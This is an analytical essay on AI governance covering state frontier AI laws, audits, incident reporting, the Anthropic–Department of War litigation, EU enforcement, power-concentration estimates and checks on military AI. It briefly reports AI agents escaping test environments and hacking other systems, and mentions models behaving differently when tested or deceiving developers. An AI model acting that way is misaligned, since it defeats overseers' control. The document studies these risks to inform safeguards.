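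States, rather than Congress, have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, and companies have visibly influenced them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut those models down. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024.

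Wiener returned a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It is mainly a transparency law, and an audit requirement in an earlier draft was dropped before it passed. New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul's signature that December.

| Law | What earlier versions included | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A duty of care (in SB 1047); independent audits from 2030 (in a draft of SB 53) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
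| New York, RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations; a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

The New York law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of them, and far less for the leaders. But the threshold exempts small companies, so the law is a poor barrier against newcomers, even if large developers wanted one, as Stigler's theory suggests.

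These changes happened before anyone voted in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future had announced that it would target Bores a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so the threat of election spending may have played a part. But most of the pressure came from lobbying and the governors' fear of losing investment. The changes may not all have been bad. Some academics had also opposed SB 1047 because they thought it would discourage companies from releasing open models, and lobbyists sometimes point out real defects.

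In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The idea became law there within a year of companies helping to defeat it in another state, which is a strong argument for leaving several governments free to act.

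This is also why preemption matters so much to the industry. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. A single strong national law could be simpler and cover more companies, but the main federal proposals of 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them with comparable ones.

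In May 2025, the House voted to block enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026. The industry's money and access to the White House had not yet been enough to win in Congress on the issue it cared about most.

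### Whether audits and incident reports would inform the public

Companies' control of information is harder to reduce than their election spending. Audits are the most direct attempt to reduce that control, because an auditor can examine training records and safety tests that outsiders never see. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories. Auditors for those factories were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone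 might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The reformed auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories then polluted less.

AI auditors would have a harder job, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The lesson about incentives should still apply. The public will learn much more from Illinois's audits if developers can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding, and if the auditor publishes enough for others to check the reasoning.

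Incident reports depend even more on the company, which must notice a problem and decide that it meets the legal definition. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's law involve harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. Many near misses would fall outside the list, though they are often the most useful warnings. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties, and the system has collected far more reports of near misses than there have been crashes.

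California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This protects security details and may encourage companies to report honestly, but it makes the reports less useful for informing the public, since voters won't learn which company had the problem. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the company's name, the type of incident and the remedy, and delay the technical details until they are safe to release.

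A duty to report injuries could have alerted regulators in 1964 to bone disease among vinyl chloride workers, ten years before the cancer deaths made the danger public. Audits and incident reports would give opponents of a dangerous AI system similar evidence earlier. But they would do little to reduce governments' dependence on AI investment, which could make officials reluctant to act even when they know about the danger.

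## Governments as a check on companies and as a danger in their own right

Governments usually have to act on what audits and incident reports reveal about large companies. But a government strong enough to enforce safety laws against an AI developer, or to close it, is also strong enough to take over what the developer has built. In February 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, threatened something close to this when he warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Anthropic's AI model Claude without any of its limits on military use. The act is a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

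### A corridor between two failures

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson compare the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, complain and resist. A state that is much stronger than society rules as a despot, as China's has for most of its history. When society is much stronger, the state can't settle feuds, collect taxes or protect people from local bosses. Liberty develops in the corridor between these conditions, where neither side dominates and each has to keep growing to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

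Their formal model explains why a balance can last. State and society each invest in strength, then compete to get their way. If their strengths are 10 and 9, a little more effort could change the result, so both keep investing. If they are 10 and 2, the weaker side cannot hope to catch up and stops investing. The stronger side can then invest less too, so the theory predicts that the most capable states will be the ones that face strong societies.

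The same shock can push countries in opposite directions, depending on where they start. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the pressure of war helped bring Switzerland into the corridor, where state and society keep each other in check, but made Prussia more despotic and left Montenegro with hardly any state. AI could be such a shock if it made the state stronger and less dependent on its citizens. A country might then leave the corridor even if no rights were repealed.

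A serious criticism of the theory is that the corridor is much easier to identify afterwards than in advance. There is no agreed way to measure the power of a society, so researchers can easily place free countries inside the corridor because they are free and failed ones outside it because they failed. The theory would then explain every outcome without predicting any. It is still useful as a warning that a law which strengthens the state should also strengthen somebody who can restrain it, but a legislature can't use it to work out how much state power or restraint is enough.

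Companies are also hard to place in the division between state and society. A large AI developer is part of society when it takes a government to court, but it is also one of the powers that society needs the state to protect it from.

### How presidents came to control nuclear weapons

The American government kept nuclear weapons almost completely out of private control, but controlling the government itself was harder. DuPont and other companies built and ran plants for the Manhattan Project, but as contractors, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of nearly all material that could fuel a bomb.

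Wartime secrecy kept almost everyone who might have objected to the atomic bomb project from knowing about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into military spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. A few congressional leaders had learned of the project in 1944, mainly so they could get its funding approved without debate.

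Presidential control of atomic bombs began partly as a restraint on the army, which had used both bombs under a single general order. After Nagasaki was destroyed, Truman told the army not to drop another without his express permission. Congress then had one real success when it created a civilian commission to run atomic energy, after scientists campaigned against a bill backed by the War Department that would have given military officers a large role. But the Act that created the commission also imposed heavy secrecy, so the public had little say in what the civilians did. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers secretly recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman announced the following January that work would go ahead, before the public had heard the scientists' reasons.

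Congress had more influence when it could inspect things for itself. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to information from the Atomic Energy Commission and employed its own experts. In 1960 members visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, guarded in some cases by only a single American sentry. Their alarm contributed to President Kennedy's decision in 1962 to fit such weapons with coded locks. Congress also forced a moratorium on underground nuclear tests in 1992 by attaching it to a spending bill.

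These safeguards, including the locks that stop a rogue officer or an ally from using a weapon, gave no one a veto over the president. In 1973 an air force major in training for missile duty, Harold Hering, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him. The following year the secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from Richard Nixon, an improvised safeguard with no clear basis in law. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority in 2017, the first in Congress for about forty years. Bills to require a declaration of war before a first strike have not passed.

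This authority was concentrated because a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack, which is too little time for a vote. But the power also covers first strikes, where there may be plenty of time. The arrangement began with an emergency but came to apply to other decisions too, and it has lasted for about eighty years.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Unlike nuclear weapons, the leading AI systems belong to private companies, which sell them to millions of customers. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public account of how those two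 limits led to a lawsuit, drawing on emails and statements that neither side disputes.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January, Amodei also argued publicly for firm limits in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

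Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

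Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and others began removing Claude within days. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

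The formal designation came on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which an under secretary, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

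| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A power dating from 2010 to exclude suppliers from national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: let the designation stand during the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, with one dissent |
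| Central reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job |

The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. The judge thought the government's conduct contradicted this. The department had kept negotiating after the designation, and several agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The memo also gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. The court concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a hearing before punishment. It added that the department was free to choose another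 supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might together justify the designation. Those two judges formed the majority in September.

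That reasoning could apply far beyond Anthropic, because every large AI model is unpredictable to some degree. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms even though Congress had explained what kind of threat it had in mind.

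On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the California ruling stops it from making contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

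### Resistance to the state or defiance of it

On one reading, Anthropic defended the public against a government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance and killing, and the government tried to ruin the company as an example to others. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for what concentrated control of AI could bring. Many people and groups that rarely agree supported Anthropic in court, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

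On the other reading, unelected executives tried to overrule an elected government on how to fight a war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business. But an army can't easily plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the army depends on. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said during negotiations in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit, which no general would want to do in the middle of an attack.

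The two readings are mostly about different acts. Companies are ordinarily free to refuse to sell on a customer's terms, and Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Refusal becomes a veto only when there is no other supplier. Hegseth himself said he had many others, and OpenAI's deal supported this. If one company ever had a long lead over the rest, Thayer's objection would be much stronger, and a government would have good reason to want a guarantee of supply.

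The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor is harder to defend. The department could have protected itself by cancelling the contract. The wider ban made sense mainly as punishment, and it gave every other AI company a reason to keep its doubts private. Even so, Anthropic's limits gave the public little protection. They existed only in a contract, the company could not see how the department used Claude, and a competitor could accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Congress could have settled by law whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human approval, but it had not, so the dispute was left to a cabinet secretary and a chief executive.

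### A regulator without an army

Europe is treating the same companies very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

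Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. But the Commission has to show that the company broke a published rule, the company can respond before it is fined, and the EU's courts can overturn the decision. The US government, by contrast, announced its measures against Anthropic on social media before it had completed the legal steps.

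The Commission also has less to gain from taking over a model, because it has no army or intelligence service that would use one. This makes it a safer regulator, though not always an effective one. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Commission may have almost no power over the experiments that went wrong, despite its large powers over finished products.

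The American government has asked much less of AI companies on safety. On 29 September executives and President Trump signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that two weeks later a new body called the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting. Michael is the official whose memo had treated Anthropic's public statements as evidence against the company. A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous failure would have reason to wonder how Michael might use the report.

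Nvidia's change of chief executive shows a government influencing a company with even less procedure. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, citing input from the US government and saying his return posed no risk to national security. Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

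A president's boast doesn't prove that he made the decision, and a government has a legitimate interest in who runs the company that designs most of the world's AI chips. But outsiders can't tell what the government told the board or what standard it applied. If a chief executive owes his position partly to a president, he may find it harder to refuse the president a favour. The president may also be slower to enforce export controls against a company whose leader he has publicly backed. The public learned more when the Senate questioned Huang about chip smuggling at an open hearing on 3 December than it had from the private assurances.

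### An estimate of 23 per cent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by Forethought, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's long-run direction, with nobody able to remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time, so that the systems do what their controllers intend.

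Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of that figure. Two routes contribute more than any others. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI developer. Torges gives the leaders of AI companies a smaller share, about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and stop it. In this estimate, governments are the larger danger because of the same strength that makes them a useful check on companies.

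Torges listed the routes and gave each a range, drawing on intuition and a small quantitative model. For example, the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies got 2 to 10 per cent, which has a midpoint of 6. The midpoints of all the ranges add up to about 23 per cent. Less likely routes that Torges did not analyse might raise the total to 25 per cent.

The number is still a guess, because the model's inputs are also guesses, only more detailed ones. A weather forecaster who gives a 23 per cent chance of rain on hundreds of days can count how often it rained, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way. The routes also share assumptions, so their errors won't cancel out. Nearly all of them rely on a 70 per cent chance that one country could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest, and lowering that to 35 per cent would roughly halve the total. There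 is some reason to doubt the 70 per cent figure, since no country now earns more than a quarter of world output, as 80,000 Hours points out.

The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If a reader gives the first a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, the contribution to the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7 per cent. The estimate also leaves out gradual disempowerment. Its threshold of 25 people is generous enough that China's Politburo, which had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022, would count if its collective rule ever extended to the whole world.

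The list of routes is more useful than the total because it lets critics identify exactly which step they think is wrong. For instance, the low figure for companies depends on governments noticing what a company is doing. If a company could hide its most capable system, or if ministries could not function without it, company leaders should be assigned a larger share of the risk.

### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and the opposition

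If the executive branch had much better AI than everyone else, it could draft regulations, find loopholes and analyse intercepted messages faster than anyone could check its work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems, so that a small group can't keep the most dangerous abilities to itself. A parliamentary committee could use AI to search a defence budget for hidden programmes, and an opposition party could test whether a proposed emergency law allowed more than ministers admitted. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) hopes that citizens will also use AI to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their earlier statements.

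Access to AI is of little use to courts and legislatures if the executive controls it. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the American government through an executive agency, the General Services Administration. After Trump's order in February, the agency suspended every Anthropic model on the platform it runs for federal agencies. Courts and legislatures that bought AI this way could lose it just when they were investigating the president. They would need their own budgets, computing power and contracts, preferably with a different supplier from the executive's, since a hidden flaw or loyalty in one company's model would otherwise affect all three branches.

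Good models also can't analyse documents that nobody hands over. The California judge could see the weakness of the case against Anthropic without an advanced AI system because she had the legal power to demand the government's records, which included a four-page memo. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy likewise found the lone sentries because its members could visit the bases. Rights to information should therefore come first, with AI to help people understand what they obtain. Congress would benefit from that help, since in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members independent technical advice.

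Opposition parties are a harder case, because they would use the same tools to win elections. Giving a party secret military models would be reckless. A neutral parliamentary service could answer technical questions for every party on equal terms, while a few members from each side with security clearance could see the secret material. A majority could still vote to abolish the service, but it would have to do so in public.

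This matters because a small group could take control while elections continued. In a scenario that Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. An opposition that could not find out who was making the decisions could do little to challenge them.

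### Military AI that answers to law

If machines replace soldiers, rulers will no longer have to worry about mutiny. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers must refuse plainly illegal ones. Davidson and colleagues have suggested that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup.

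The obvious weakness is that somebody has to decide what the law is. If the system accepts the opinion of the president's own lawyers, it will obey the president. If it decides for itself, generals will have a weapon whose legal judgement they can't predict, and an enemy might learn to trick it into not acting. Allowing customers "all lawful uses" of a model does not solve this problem, because it leaves the customer to decide what is lawful and places no requirements on the model.

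A more practical approach is to set different rules for foreign combat and domestic force. Speed matters on a foreign battlefield and military lawyers already review targets there, while at home there is usually time to ask a judge and the danger of a coup is greatest. Legislatures could require a second authorisation from outside the executive before armed or mass surveillance systems can operate at home. They could have this requirement built into the software, much as engineers built codes into nuclear weapons.

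Requiring two officials to approve an operation makes abuse less likely but also blocks more legitimate operations. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a given official would authorise an illegal operation. If two officials must agree and they decide independently, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent. But if each also has a 2 per cent chance of being out of reach, or of wrongly refusing, when the operation is legitimate, the chance that a necessary operation is not approved rises from 2 to about 4 per cent. That increase is acceptable for domestic surveillance but not for shooting down a missile. The added protection also disappears if the president can appoint a loyal friend as the second official, because the two decisions are then no longer independent.

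Any such system would need an independent record of who gave which orders, and a rule that no single office could replace the model or change its instructions. Without them, a leader who disliked the safeguard could install a different model. A safeguard in law would also be harder to undo than one in policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

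Rules of this kind would not bind an autocracy, which accounts for one of Torges's two largest routes, and a democracy worried about falling behind might be tempted to drop its own. Limits on domestic use should be the easiest to keep, because requiring a second approval for surveillance at home does not weaken a country's defences abroad. These limits would also be easier to pass now, while governments still need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.
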